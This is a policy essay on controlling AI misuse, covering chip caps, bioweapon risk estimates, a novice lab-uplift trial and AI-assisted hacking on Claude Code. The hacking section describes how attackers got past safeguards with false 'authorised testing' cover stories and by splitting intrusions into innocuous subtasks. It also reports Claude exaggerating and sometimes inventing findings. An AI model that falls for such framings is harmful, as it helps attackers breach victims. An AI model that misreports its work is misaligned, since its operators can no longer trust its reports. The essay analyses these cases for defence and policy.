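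The disagreement is about what a policy is meant to restrict. A frontier target is the most advanced AI of the day, which costs more to train every year. A fixed-capability target is a set level of ability, such as helping a novice hack a power grid, and it costs less to reach every year. Misuse by terrorists is a fixed-capability problem, because a model that can help someone make a pathogen is just as dangerous after a better one comes out.

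Toner compared this to an imaginary world in which bomb-makers needed less and less uranium. Inspectors could start by watching a few enrichment plants, but eventually they would have to watch anyone with a large plot of land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium. Each year the inspections would intrude on more people and catch fewer of the dangerous ones. Toner wrote that AI that needed a world-class computing cluster can often run on a laptop's gaming chip only a couple of years later. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) had earlier called this spread the "access effect" and concluded that regulating who creates such models would become increasingly hard.

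Toner conceded that export controls can reduce the number of players able to build the clusters of hundreds of thousands of chips needed to train the best models, though they cannot stop someone from putting eight chips in a basement. Similarly, Toner thought that location checks and other controls in a chip's firmware look unpromising against terrorists but might one day help the United States and China verify an agreement on advanced AI.

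This undercuts part of the case for planning around non-state actors first, which assumes that the available controls work best on small actors. According to Toner, chip controls do most against actors who want to be at the frontier, nearly all of which are states or large companies. *Chipping Away at Chinese AI Risks* (Uren, 2026) describes the Trump administration as trying to deal with two separate risks, powerful Chinese AI and hacking tools that anyone can use. The first is mostly a frontier target and the second a fixed-capability one, so a measure that helps with one may do little for the other.

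Toner may have overstated the contrast with Hendrycks and colleagues. Toner reads them as wanting to deny access indefinitely, but they also describe denial as a way to gain time to harden infrastructure. Toner found that many other advocates of nonproliferation, when pressed, wanted only a delay of a year or two, and worried at least as much about humans losing control of AI. The essay's argument does not cover that danger, because people have long experience adapting to criminals' use of new tools but none dealing with machines more capable than themselves.

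### When a control limits quantity instead of raising the price

Toner's concession is hard to see in the worked example, where tripling the price had no effect on the great power. American rules on sales to China aim instead to limit the number of chips the country can buy, and such a limit constrains even a buyer willing to pay ten times the price.

Suppose that training a new model takes 100,000 chips running for three months, and that a cap leaves a rival state with only 25,000. If the work divides neatly, the state can run its chips four times as long and finish in a year, nine months later than it would have without the cap. Tripling the price would not have delayed it. The cap has no effect on a criminal group that could never have afforded 25,000 chips, but a higher price would delay poor actors like this one.

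If the state wants to keep up with the frontier, and the next generation of models needs four times as much computing, its 25,000 chips would take four years to train one, and it would fall further behind with each generation. If it only wants the capability of the first model, better algorithms help it. With efficiency doubling every 8.4 months, training that model would need a quarter as many chips after about 17 months, so the state could do it in the original three months. A cap on chips can therefore keep a great power behind the frontier for some time, but it cannot keep it from any particular dangerous ability for long.

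A cap also works only if the state can't smuggle chips or make its own. Otherwise it just raises the price, which the example suggests a great power will pay. AEI's *Beijing Wants to Lock Down AI. Washington Should Open It Up* points to a Chinese model released in June 2026 that might match Anthropic's Mythos at cybersecurity and whose developer reportedly trained it on Chinese-made chips. These claims are uncertain, and one model does not show that China can make enough chips to stay at the frontier. But if the reports are right, the cap on foreign chips did not keep that capability out of China's reach.

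The spread of hardware creates a slower problem. *The Closing Window* (2026) argues that smuggling and legal sales could spread so many untracked chips that no government could rule out large hidden stocks. Researchers are also getting better at training a model across scattered computers. Nobody knows how much untracked hardware would be too much, and a government cannot easily undo the spread, so the paper advises acting before the evidence is clear. That advice makes sense for anyone who wants to keep the option of restraining states, but some of the restrictions will turn out to have been unnecessary.

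An international limit on large training runs would face a similar difficulty. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), which examines how inspectors could enforce such a limit, notes that the threshold has to keep falling to cover the same dangerous abilities. If algorithms double in efficiency every 8.4 months, a threshold that starts at 100,000 chips would have to fall to about 700 after five years. According to the paper, finding hidden chips is the part of enforcement most likely to fail as the threshold drops. This problem arises only if the rule targets a fixed level of capability, since a rule aimed at the frontier could keep its threshold the same or raise it.

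The distinction between targeting states and targeting non-state actors could weaken. *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* (2025) presents a model in which each extra unit of computing adds less than the one before, so the advantage of very large AI models over cheap ones shrinks. Being first to the frontier would then matter less, and capping a rival's chips would achieve less, even against a state. This result depends on assuming diminishing returns, and a small lead can still decide some contests, such as finding software flaws, where the side that finds them first can use them or fix them.

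### What a short delay is worth

If denial cannot last, its value depends on how people use the time it gives them. Toner calls the period between a capability's first appearance at the frontier and its wide availability an adaptation buffer. In that period, governments and companies know what attackers will soon be able to do and can prepare. They could help power and water companies rework their security, build the newest models' skills into defensive software, screen orders for synthetic DNA, or stockpile protective equipment. Toner offered these as rough ideas, not expert recommendations.

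In the worked example, suppose that protecting the criminal group's likely targets takes 30 months. Without the control, the group gets the capability after 26 months and has four months to attack unprotected targets. The control's modest delay of 9.5 months removes this danger entirely, because the group then gets the capability about five months after the targets are protected. If protecting the targets took five years, the same control would cut the exposed period from 34 months to about 25. If nobody protected them, the control would only delay the attacks.

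Toner supports two ways to lengthen a buffer. Developers can keep their newest models private for a while, or forecasters and testers can give earlier warning. In the example, learning of the capability six months sooner helps defenders as much as a control that doubles the capability's cost, and it probably costs much less. But early warning only helps if someone acts on it. By early 2025, Toner already thought the buffer had begun for models able to help novices make known pathogens. If buffers last a couple of years, most of that one has passed.

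According to the essay, this approach could fail if several threats arrive at once, if a new technique suddenly makes models that people have already downloaded much better at hacking, or if owners of critical infrastructure are very slow to change. Any of these could leave a buffer too short to use.

Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, asked whether the delay from withholding an AI model favours sophisticated attackers or ordinary defenders. Both groups are assumed to look for a substitute. They might steal the withheld model, distil it, buy access through a middleman or use a foreign release. Each route has a constant rate of success, and the rates add together. If an attacker had three independent routes that each took two years on average, the first success would come after eight months on average. Closing one route would lengthen the average wait to a year, and closing two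 would lengthen it to two years.

In Commey's baseline, sophisticated attackers find a substitute after about 1.05 years on average and defenders after about 1.43. These figures are assumed rather than measured, but it is plausible that defenders take longer, since a small hospital is unlikely to steal a model or set up false accounts. After one year, about 61 per cent of the sophisticated attackers would have a substitute, against about 50 per cent of the defenders. Publishing the model would therefore help defenders slightly more than sophisticated attackers. It would help casual attackers far more than either group, because they have almost no other route. Commey does not conclude that developers should publish, and each of the four release policies in the study comes out best under some assumptions.

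One of those policies gives selected defenders the model before the public. It gives them a useful head start only if they finish protecting themselves before attackers find a substitute and before the public release. Under Commey's assumptions, the chance of that is

*P* = *μ* / (*μ* + *λ*) × (1 − e^(−(*μ* + *λ*)*τ*))

where *μ* is the rate at which defenders finish, *λ* is the rate at which attackers find substitutes and *τ* is the length of the window in years. The table uses Commey's *λ* of 0.95 a year for the sophisticated attackers. The deployment times and window lengths are illustrative.

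| Attacker | Defenders' average time to deploy | Head start with a one-year window | Head start with a four-year window |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sophisticated | 2 years | 26% | 34% |
| Sophisticated | 6 months | 64% | 68% |
| No other route | 2 years | 39% | 86% |
| No other route | 6 months | 86% | Nearly 100% |

Making the window four times as long adds only 4 to 8 percentage points against sophisticated attackers, because they find their own way in. Speeding up the defenders adds well over 30 points. Against attackers with no other way in, slow defenders gain a great deal from a longer window. So withholding a model does the most good against small actors, while faster defence helps against both kinds. The figures somewhat overstate the defenders' success because they treat deployment as a single event, when thousands of organisations have to act and some will be very late. Commey also leaves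 out fixes that do not work and selected recipients who leak the model.

Sytsma recommends also using the time a control provides to protect a different kind of barrier, the inputs needed to turn an AI capability into actual harm, which may remain scarce long after the models are widely available. To extend the worked example, suppose an attack also needs laboratory equipment and materials that cost $200,000, and that this price does not fall. The individual with $50,000 to spend is then shut out permanently, however cheap the AI becomes. The criminal group, with $5 million to spend, is delayed by only about two more weeks, and the added delay for a great power is negligible.

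This kind of barrier depends on the other inputs staying expensive. That is more plausible for biological weapons, which need physical materials and practical skill, than for hacking, which may need little more than a computer and a target with unpatched software.

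## Biological weapons: estimates for lone attackers and the case for watching states

AI helps an attacker make a biological weapon only if it can compensate for something the attacker lacks, such as laboratory skill. AI companies test their models for this, usually with a novice attacker in mind. In December 2025 OpenAI described GPT-5.2 as "on the cusp" of helping novices cause severe biological harm, according to Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?*. Yet most of the biosecurity experts interviewed for the article worried more about sophisticated actors.

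### Why the tests imagine a novice

Companies try to measure uplift, which is how much more a person or group can do with AI than without it. An actor who can already make a dangerous virus has little uplift to gain. *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025), a report for the research organisation GovAI, gave this as a reason to study lone attackers. It cites Rose and colleagues (2024), who gave novices at most a 5 per cent chance of succeeding with a pandemic pathogen today and highly skilled individuals 55 to 75 per cent. The consultancy Gryphon Scientific concluded in 2016 that states often have the ability already.

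There are also far more novices than experts. Righetti estimated that about 20 million people worldwide have a science or engineering bachelor's degree and enough money to try, compared with 150,000 who have a doctorate in laboratory biology. Anthropic warned in an older version of its safety policy that such help "could greatly increase the number of actors" able to do this kind of damage.

Convenience probably plays a part too, because a company can recruit students for a laboratory trial but cannot run one on a government weapons program. Anthropic has admitted that its understanding of the likely attackers is limited, partly because it lacks access to restricted information.

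### The GovAI estimate, factor by factor

Righetti estimated the chance that a lone attacker causes an epidemic that kills more than 10,000 people. "Lone" here covers groups of up to five who take no direction from a terrorist organisation or a state. The estimate multiplies six factors:

expected deaths a year = *A* × *L* × *O* × *R* × *E* × *D*

- *A* is the number of people with a given level of education and enough money.
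- *L* is the share of them who could make a known virus in a laboratory.
- *O* is the share of those who could also manage it in the real world, where they must obtain materials and avoid the police.
- *R* is the share who would try in a given year.
- *E* is the chance that an attack becomes an epidemic.
- *D* is the number of deaths if it does.

The first five factors give the annual chance of an epidemic. Righetti estimated them for three groups of people, both for today and for a future in which AI has become a good coach. AI would count as a good coach if, in a randomised trial, it enabled an extra 10 per cent of science graduates to complete the laboratory work within three months, and if a panel of national security judges rated the attack plans that graduates made with its help as satisfactory.

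The table uses Righetti's central values. The rows for capable people and for the chance of an attack come from multiplying them.

| | Laboratory biology PhDs | Science and engineering bachelors | Everyone else with the means |
|---|---|---|---|
| *A*: number of people | 150,000 | 20 million | 200 million |
| *L*: today → with AI coach | 20% → 40% | 1% → 11% | 0.1% → 1% |
| *O*: both cases | 67% | 26% | 26% |
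| Capable people | 20,000 → 40,000 | 52,000 → 572,000 | 52,000 → 520,000 |
| *R*: attempts per million capable people a year | 0.3 → 0.3 | 0.03 → 0.06 | 0.01 → 0.02 |
| Annual chance of an attack | 0.60% → 1.21% | 0.16% → 3.43% | 0.05% → 1.04% |

Adding the three groups gives a 0.81 per cent chance of an attack each year today and 5.7 per cent with the coach. Righetti put *E* at about 20 per cent, so the annual chance of an epidemic rises from 0.16 per cent to 1.14 per cent. Righetti's own results are 0.15 and 1.05 per cent. They differ slightly because Righetti gave each factor a range, drew values from those ranges 100,000 times and reported the middle of the results, which need not equal the product of the central values. The gap is wider for deaths. With *D* at 2.5 million, multiplying gives about 4,000 expected deaths a year today, while the simulation gives 2,000. (Several of Righetti's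 tables label *O* as the share whom someone would catch or stop, but the arithmetic works only if it is the share who succeed.)

Today about three-quarters of the estimated risk comes from people with doctorates, although they are by far the smallest group. With the coach, three-fifths would come from people with bachelor's degrees. So the usual concern about AI-assisted novices applies to a future in which AI passes Righetti's tests. Until then, a planner who accepts these numbers should worry more about trained biologists. The leading suspect in the 2001 anthrax letters, which killed five people in the United States, was an anthrax researcher.

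The table also relies on Righetti's assumption that twice as many capable people without doctorates would try once AI made success more likely. Laboratory trials cannot check this guess about motivation. Without the doubling, the annual chance would reach only 0.69 per cent, so the guess accounts for nearly half of the increase.

*R* is the hardest factor to estimate. Righetti compared would-be biological attackers with other rare offenders, such as people who try to kill US presidents, and got estimates that differed by orders of magnitude. Public records may also miss most attempts. They show about eight incidents involving the poison ricin in the United States this century, but some specialists told Righetti that more than ten people a year intend to use it.

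Righetti's 90 per cent intervals are accordingly wide, at 0.02 to 1.4 per cent a year today and 0.15 to 13 per cent with the coach. Most of the uncertainty is about how many people want to do this and whether the virus would spread, and it affects both estimates alike. The sevenfold increase is therefore more certain than either estimate, even though the intervals overlap, but it still depends on the assumption that attempts would double.

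Six subject experts and five forecasters with strong records reviewed the model and gave their own estimates. The median rose from 0.1 per cent a year (interval 0.01 to 1 per cent) to 0.6 per cent (0.1 to 3.3 per cent). This is mild support at best, because the reviewers had read Righetti's draft first and may have anchored on it. Some reviewers' ranges did not overlap.

Righetti also considered AI that could help find more dangerous viruses. This raised the annual chance of an epidemic only a little further, to 1.3 per cent, but raised expected deaths from 14,000 a year to 52,000. Such help might benefit a skilled team more than a novice, and the model largely excludes skilled teams. Righetti wrote that misuse by states needs separate analysis and that the estimate is better read as a lower bound on the total biological risk from AI at that level.

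### What happened when novices tried

AI companies can test *L*, success in the laboratory, more easily than the other factors. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reported the largest public trial of it. Righetti was one of the paper's senior authors.

The researchers recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, and assigned them at random to two groups. One group could use the internet, and the other could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the companies' safety filters turned off. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, participants worked alone in a fully equipped laboratory for four hours a day. They attempted five tasks, three of which represented the main steps in making a virus from its genetic sequence. The virus was a harmless one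 that laboratories use routinely. Staff who judged the results did not know which group a sample came from.

Only 4 of the 77 people with AI completed the three main tasks (5.2 per cent), against 5 of the 76 in the internet group, who had no AI (6.6 per cent), a difference well within chance. In cell culture, keeping cells alive and growing, 69 per cent of the AI group succeeded and 55 per cent of the internet group, a result just short of the usual standard for statistical significance. The AI group also did better on 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked.

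Over the weeks, the AI group lost some confidence in the models, while the group without them grew more convinced that AI would have helped. Both groups rated YouTube as more useful than any single AI model. These results fit what companies have found when they ask people to plan an attack with a model's help. Transformer summarised those exercises as showing that models generally speed up experts but confuse novices, partly by agreeing with them too readily and partly by leaving out details.

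The trial is weaker evidence of safety than its headline result suggests. Hong and colleagues had expected about 19 per cent of the internet group and 40 per cent of the AI group to finish. Because so few people did, the trial had only about a one-in-three chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. Its confidence interval for the effect of AI ranges from making people a quarter as likely to finish to making them 2.6 times as likely. At the top of that range, AI would have helped an extra 11 per cent of participants to finish. That is about Righetti's warning threshold, so the trial could not quite rule out an effect that large, although Righetti's test would use a harder task and give people three months.

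Hong and colleagues pooled the results from all the tasks and estimated that the success rate on the main sequence was about 1.3 times as high with AI, with a plausible range from 0.7 to 2.35. If *L* rises by that much for everyone without a doctorate and nothing else changes, the annual chance of an epidemic in the GovAI calculation rises from 0.16 per cent to about 0.18 per cent, or to 0.22 per cent at the top of the range. On this evidence, mid-2025 models made novices at most slightly more dangerous.

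It is harder to say how well the trial represents a real attacker. Participants had a laboratory, materials and a salary, which an attacker would not have. But they could not study at home or ask anyone for advice, and the trial ended after eight weeks. Righetti estimated that only about a third of people who put a month into making such a weapon would persist for three months, and about one in twelve for a year. An AI system would therefore have to help people who give up easily, unlike the trial's paid volunteers, who attended nearly every session.

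The larger problem is that the participants mostly used models that are now well over a year old. Hong and colleagues warned against treating their result as a worst case for the newest systems, and pointed to newer tools that make fewer mistakes in the work that many participants had failed at. People are also getting better at using AI. In July 2026 Anthropic released Claude Opus 5 and, partly as a precaution, treated it as able to help people make known chemical or biological weapons. Companies now find it hard to tell whether their models have this ability. According to *Behold Mythos!*, a June 2026 article from DeepLearning.AI, Anthropic found it "difficult to say" whether people with undergraduate-level knowledge could misuse its Claude Mythos 5 model in this way.

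Some defences work regardless of what AI models can do. Firms that sell synthetic DNA can check orders against lists of dangerous sequences and ask customers what they are for, though as of February 2026 no American law required this. If such checks halved *O* for people without doctorates, the annual chance of an epidemic with the AI coach would fall from 1.14 to 0.69 per cent, exactly cancelling the assumed doubling in attempts. The checks would still work against someone using an open-weight model, whose safeguards users can remove, but would do little to hinder a government that could make its own DNA.

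### What the focus on novices leaves out

Hersman and Nelson (2026), two security specialists, argue in a TIME opinion piece, *The Weapons of Mass Destruction AI Security Gap*, that AI companies and their advisers are "overly focused" on a "lone wolf virus terrorist". They say that threats from states and terrorist groups get too little study, and that tests for pandemic viruses reveal little about chemical weapons or explosives, which involve different technical steps. They add that companies lack the secret intelligence needed to judge which attackers are realistic, while governments lack the companies' data on suspicious users. They want partnerships in which staff with security clearances can see both kinds of information.

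Hersman and Nelson's remedy seems sensible whichever actor matters most, but their piece supports a state focus less than it first appears to. They don't estimate the harm states might do, and many of the neglected threats they describe would come from individuals and terrorist groups. Similarly, the experts who told Transformer that they feared sophisticated actors were not necessarily thinking of governments, as the article's own example is a disgruntled virologist.

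The historical record is stronger evidence. Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult, sought biological weapons to wipe out humanity. It had far more money than most terrorist groups and, by Righetti's figures, spent about $60 million on weapons of mass destruction. Its two biological attacks in Tokyo failed, according to *Overstatements and Understatements in the Debate on Synthetic Biology, Bioterrorism and Ethics*. The cult turned to the nerve agent sarin, a chemical weapon, and killed 14 people on the Tokyo subway in 1995.

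The Soviet Union spent about $35 billion on its biological weapons, nearly 600 times as much. Over decades, its scientists developed agents that resisted treatment and were harder to diagnose. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Terrorists using biological agents killed nine people from 1970 to 2019, about a seventh as many as that one accident in a state program.

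Money explains only part of this. Iraq spent about $80 million on its program and South Africa about $30 million, so Aum Shinrikyo had the budget of a small state. Those governments also had time, since Iraq's program ran for 16 years and South Africa's for 13, and neither had to hide from its own police. But neither program seems to have caused an epidemic, so the existence of a state program doesn't mean it will eventually kill on a large scale.

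Aum Shinrikyo had more than five people working on its weapons, so Righetti's definition of a lone attacker excludes it. The GovAI model therefore covers neither of these cases. AI may make the most difference to a patient group like Aum, which had the intent and the money but failed at the science.

### How much AI could add to a state program

States need AI's help less, because most states that want a known pathogen can hire people who know how to make it. Tests of uplift will therefore tend to show only a small danger from states. But a state program can act on good advice, which many of the novices in the trial could not do. AI might help a state program design new agents, finish sooner or manage with fewer people, which would make the program easier to hide.

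A small hostile state probably stands to gain more from AI than a great power does. According to Anthropic's current safety policy, the main obstacle to new biological weapons is a shortage of top specialists, of whom there may be only hundreds in the world. The United States and China can find such people at home, but a sanctioned government often cannot. AI that could do the specialists' work would remove that obstacle.

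Intentions are harder to assess. Most governments that could build these weapons choose not to, because they fear retaliation or infecting their own people, or because they accept the 1972 treaty that bans them. If AI made the weapons cheaper, easier to hide or easier to control, some leaders might change their minds. Righetti assumed a similar effect for individuals, and it accounted for nearly half of the estimated increase in risk. Nobody has made a comparable estimate for governments.

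### Terrorism and state use on one scale

Before modern AI, Millett and Snyder-Beattie (2017) used historical records in *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity* to estimate how often state and non-state biological attacks happen and how many people they kill. For terrorism and crime, they found about one incident a year, usually with few or no deaths. For states, they counted 18 uses or possible uses of biological weapons between 1915 and 2000, or about one every five years. They halved this rate because many occurred during wars between great powers, which are rare, and most came before the 1972 treaty.

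The last column of the table multiplies their figures.

| Kind of attack | How often | Deaths each time | Average deaths a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terrorism or crime | Once a year | 1 to 10 | 1 to 10 |
| State use, smaller | Once in 10 years | 100 to 1,000 | 10 to 100 |
| State use, larger | Once in 100 years | 10,000 to 100,000 | 100 to 1,000 |

On these figures, biological warfare by states kills about a hundred times as many people in an average year as terrorism does. But Millett and Snyder-Beattie found the reverse when they extended the historical pattern, in which larger attacks are steadily rarer, to events that could end in human extinction. They estimated the risk at about 1.4 in a million a year from terrorism and 0.5 in a million from biological warfare. I would put little weight on this result. It treats an attack that kills billions as a rarer version of one that kills a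 handful, although the two also differ in the skill they require. Millett and Snyder-Beattie offered the numbers only as rough guides to orders of magnitude.

The GovAI figures are hard to compare with the table, because Righetti's 2,000 expected deaths a year come almost entirely from an epidemic that no lone attacker has ever caused. A fairer comparison is how often a state program would have to cause an epidemic of the same average size, by attack or accident, to match Righetti's figures. That is about once in 670 years for lone attackers today, and about once in 95 years for lone attackers with an AI coach.

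One Japanese biological attack on China in the Second World War started a regional outbreak and killed an estimated 30,000 people, which would probably meet Righetti's definition of an epidemic. One such event in the 85 years that Millett and Snyder-Beattie covered is close to the rate in the AI scenario. But the attack killed far fewer than the 2.5 million people Righetti assumes, and it happened in a war between major powers, before the treaty and most modern medicine. One case is not enough to settle the question. Someone who expects another great-power war this century has good reason to rank states first, while someone who expects peace and rapid progress in AI coaching could reasonably rank lone attackers first.

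Extra effort against state programs might also be cheaper than it seems. In 2017 the biological weapons treaty had a support staff of three and a budget below $1 million a year, while the organisation that polices the chemical weapons ban had about $77 million. Millett and Snyder-Beattie thought that strengthening the treaty could do a lot to reduce the risk from states. But more staff alone would not have exposed the Soviet program, which continued in secret for about twenty years after Moscow signed the treaty.

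### Which attackers the company thresholds name

AI companies set capability thresholds, levels of ability at which they promise stronger safeguards. The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) in force from July has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons and another for AI that automates research.

| Threshold | Attacker it describes | Protection Anthropic recommends for the whole industry |
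|---|---|---|
| Help with known weapons | Individuals or groups with basic technical training, such as a science degree | Filters that are hard to get round, and precautions against opportunistic theft of model weights |
| Help with new weapons | A well-resourced team, for example with millions of dollars and recent PhDs from top programs | Similar measures that hold against well-resourced attackers, with security of roughly SL4 |
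| Automated research | Any user, including teams that top-tier states back | Security of roughly SL4, and strict controls on insiders |

Top-tier states appear only in the last row, which concerns research in general. For biological weapons, the most capable actor the policy considers is a well-resourced team, and Anthropic says it had in mind the sorts of team that would be realistic for actual attackers. The wording was different earlier. Anthropic (2026) lists a March 2025 revision that added a threshold for AI that could substantially help "moderately resourced state programs". *CB Threat Models*, a summary of Anthropic's assessment of an earlier Mythos model, shows that by spring 2026 the wording had become "moderately resourced expert-backed teams". The current version came with a revision in May 2026.

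Dropping the word "state" may matter little to how much a model helps. A team with a few million dollars and some good scientists could work for a small government, a cult or nobody, and the model would help it about as much in each case. The change does affect planning, because safeguards work better against some of these teams than others. Filters and account checks can frustrate a private team that has no other way to get a strong model, but a government might steal the weights or build its own.

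Anthropic has so far judged that its models fall short of the threshold for new weapons, but when it released Claude Mythos 5 in June 2026, it called this judgement much less clear than for earlier models (Anthropic, 2026). It also thought that, without safeguards, the model could significantly help well-resourced attackers. In its *Review of the CB Risk Determination*, an outside assessment of the next version, MCNAIR noted that the most recent automated test it knew of for this threshold was run in May on an earlier model.

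Anthropic's own plan for the higher threshold is more modest than its advice to the industry. The company promises to extend its existing protections to more uses but does not commit to SL4. It also plans to identify the most worrying ways an attack could happen and advise policymakers on detecting and responding to them early. If a state program never uses a company's models, that advice may be the most useful thing the company can provide.

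## AI-assisted hacking: a state campaign, a criminal's campaign and the restricted release of Claude Mythos

No known attacker has caused an epidemic with AI's help, so the argument about biological weapons depends on estimates. But hackers already use AI to break into computer networks, and AI companies have caught some of them. In 2025 Anthropic disclosed two such campaigns three months apart, one by a criminal and the other by a state-sponsored group. In 2026 the company and the US government tried several ways to keep much stronger hacking tools from both kinds of actor.

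### Two campaigns on the same service

Both attackers used Claude Code, a tool that lets Anthropic's Claude models write and run software for a user. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (August 2025) describes a criminal who stole data from healthcare providers, emergency services, government bodies and religious institutions, then threatened to publish it. Claude analyzed the victims' financial records to suggest how much each could pay. Most demands were between $75,000 and $500,000.

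Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (November 2025) describes a group that the company was highly confident worked for the Chinese state. The group targeted technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Its operators built a system that split each break-in into small tasks that looked harmless on their own, and assigned them to several copies of Claude.

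| | Criminal | State-sponsored group |
|---|---|---|
| Organisations | At least 17 potentially affected in about a month | About 30 targeted, a handful breached |
| Aim | Ransom | Intelligence |
| AI's share of the work | No figure published | 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work |
| Cover story told to Claude | Authorised security testing | Defensive testing by a security firm |
| What gave it away | Not disclosed | Sustained heavy activity |
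| Anthropic's response | Banned the accounts, built a new detector | Banned accounts over ten days, warned victims, improved its detectors |

The counts do not show which attacker was more successful. Anthropic described thefts by the criminal, including from a defence contractor and a financial institution, but it gave no confirmed total and called the 17 organisations only "potentially" affected. Anthropic is the only source for nearly all of this.

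The company inferred the 80 to 90 per cent figure from the speed and volume of requests, which at times reached several a second. The figure measures Claude's share of the labour, and the operators kept control of the campaign. They chose every target and, according to a shorter account by Anthropic, made perhaps four to six important decisions in each attack. In one example Claude worked for one to four hours while a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing the results. Claude also exaggerated its findings and sometimes invented them, so the operators had to check its work.

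AI can do a large share of the work in a hacking campaign without greatly increasing what the attacker can do. A government that lost access to Claude could hire more hackers or switch to another model, but a lone criminal would struggle to replace the work of a team. Some criminals depended on AI even more. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2025) describes a seller of ransomware, software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays, who could not have built the product's core parts without Claude. These cases support the claim that AI adds most to people who start with few skills or resources.

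North Korea fits that pattern better than China does. Its operatives used Claude to get and keep remote jobs at large American companies, which earned money for the regime. Such workers used to need years of training, but Anthropic found that people who could barely write code or professional English were now passing technical interviews. AI made up for the state's lack of skilled people, as it does for small criminal groups.

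Neither the state-backed group nor the criminal trained or stole a model. The state-backed group used an American company's commercial service even though its own country has an AI industry. Account monitoring was useful against a state, as it was with distillation.

However, in both campaigns Anthropic closed the accounts only after the attackers had begun breaking in. If the criminal kept a steady pace of 17 organisations a month, a ban after one week instead of one month would have spared about 13 of them. A ban also leaves attackers with whatever they already have. The criminal could still publish stolen files, and Anthropic saw signs that the Chinese group had passed its continuing access to victims' systems to other teams. By then, warning the victims probably mattered more than closing the accounts.

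### State and criminal users in 2026

Of the ten case studies in the August 2025 report, two concerned North Korean operations and one a Chinese attacker. The other seven were about extortion, malware and fraud. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers December 2025 to August 2026, describes a wider range of actors, including spyware companies, state propaganda bodies and politically motivated individuals.

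By then criminals were working much as the Chinese group had. A criminal linked to ShinyHunters, a data-theft collective, broke into one software provider and took data belonging to about 200 of its customers, with AI agents doing nearly all the work. A Russian espionage group used AI agents to check whether security products had detected its malware and to rebuild it when they had. The group targeted more than 20 organisations, mainly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe. Anthropic concluded that the methods it had described in November 2025 had spread to every class of actor it investigated, helped by free downloadable software. The spread took ten months at most, which gave defenders little time to prepare.

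Anthropic also concluded that an attacker's skill no longer reliably indicates who is behind an operation. Investigators used to treat a long, well-organised campaign as a sign that a government was responsible. If one person with AI agents can now run such a campaign, it becomes harder to aim separate controls at criminals and states, because defenders often cannot tell which they are facing until well after the attack.

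The cases from 2026 also weaken the assumption that small actors have few ways around a refusal. Some attackers stole API keys, the passwords that let a company's software use an AI model at the company's expense. One attacker used a victim's key for about three weeks to attack other organisations. Identity checks would not have stopped this, because the account belonged to a legitimate customer.

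### Why company detections are a biased sample

These cases don't show which kind of attacker is more common, because Anthropic sees only what people do with Claude. It cannot see a group that runs an open-weight model on its own computers, or a government that uses a model from its own laboratories. Sustained activity exposed the Chinese campaign, so a spy who sends a few requests a day is less likely to appear in any report. Anthropic also finds some users because others have already identified them. For example, it traced many of the North Korean accounts from public reporting and tips from partners.

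The company then picks which cases to publish, and it warned that those in the 2026 report were notable examples and not typical misuse.

A hypothetical example shows how much Anthropic's records and published cases could misrepresent the balance between state and criminal operations. Suppose that 100 state operations and 100 criminal ones use AI in a year. Half the state operations use Claude and Anthropic catches a fifth of those, which makes 10. Ninety of the criminal operations use Claude and Anthropic catches half, which makes 45. Anthropic would have recorded more than four criminal operations for every state one, although the true numbers are equal. If it published the ten most striking cases and seven involved states, readers would get the impression that state operations were more common.

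Reports from other companies help when those companies have access to different evidence. In July 2026 Microsoft described a method of stealing data through hotel Wi-Fi, and Anthropic later linked the method to the Russian group based on the group's use of Claude. Such agreement is good evidence that an operation happened, but it does not show how many other operations went undetected.

The same caution applies to the most reassuring finding in the 2026 report. Apart from one case of distillation, Anthropic found no misuse of Fable or Mythos, its strongest models. Their safeguards may have worked, but few people had access to Mythos, and Fable was generally available for only about two months of the period. Attackers may also have found the weaker models good enough.

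### Mythos and the gates around it

Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced on 7 April 2026, was better at finding and exploiting software flaws than all but the most skilled people. Anthropic kept it off general sale and shared it with selected defenders through Project Glasswing. It later sold the next version as Claude Fable 5, which had strong filters and was open to everyone, and Claude Mythos 5, which had fewer filters and was limited to approved users. The restrictions changed several times over the following months.

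| Date in 2026 | What changed | Attackers it mainly hinders | Cost to defenders |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 April | Only Glasswing partners get Mythos Preview | Those without another strong model | Most organisations cannot use it |
| 9 June | Fable 5 goes on general sale with filters | Those who cannot afford to defeat the filters | Filters block some legitimate security work |
| 12 June | US government bars foreign nationals from Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Foreign states, apparently | Everyone loses both models for at least two weeks |
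| 6 October | Three tiers of vetted access | Criminals at the lowest tier, front companies at the highest | Identity checks, stricter security and waiting |
| 30 November | Anthropic pauses general release of new advanced models | Those who depend on the public service | Ordinary defenders wait for better tools |

### Glasswing: a head start for selected defenders

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) names both state-sponsored hackers from China, Iran, North Korea and Russia and criminals who cost the world perhaps $500 billion a year. Anthropic's response to both was the same. It gave the model first to Amazon, Apple, Google, Microsoft and other launch partners, along with more than 40 organisations that build or maintain critical software, so that they could find and fix flaws before attackers had anything comparable. It also offered up to $100 million in usage credits. This is close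 to what Toner meant by using an adaptation buffer.

The partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws by June, according to *Anthropic is expanding its restricted cybersecurity AI program to roughly 200 partners* (Tolomia, 2026). Finding flaws protects people only once the flaws are fixed, and three security organisations warned in a joint study, quoted by CyberScoop, that defenders were "likely to be overwhelmed" in the near term because attackers would use AI to exploit flaws faster than defenders could patch them.

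Organisations outside the programme still benefited when a partner fixed an operating system and they installed the update. But nobody was checking the software that a hospital or water company had written for itself. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) described organisations spending two months lobbying Anthropic for access, which suggests many did not think other people's patches were enough.

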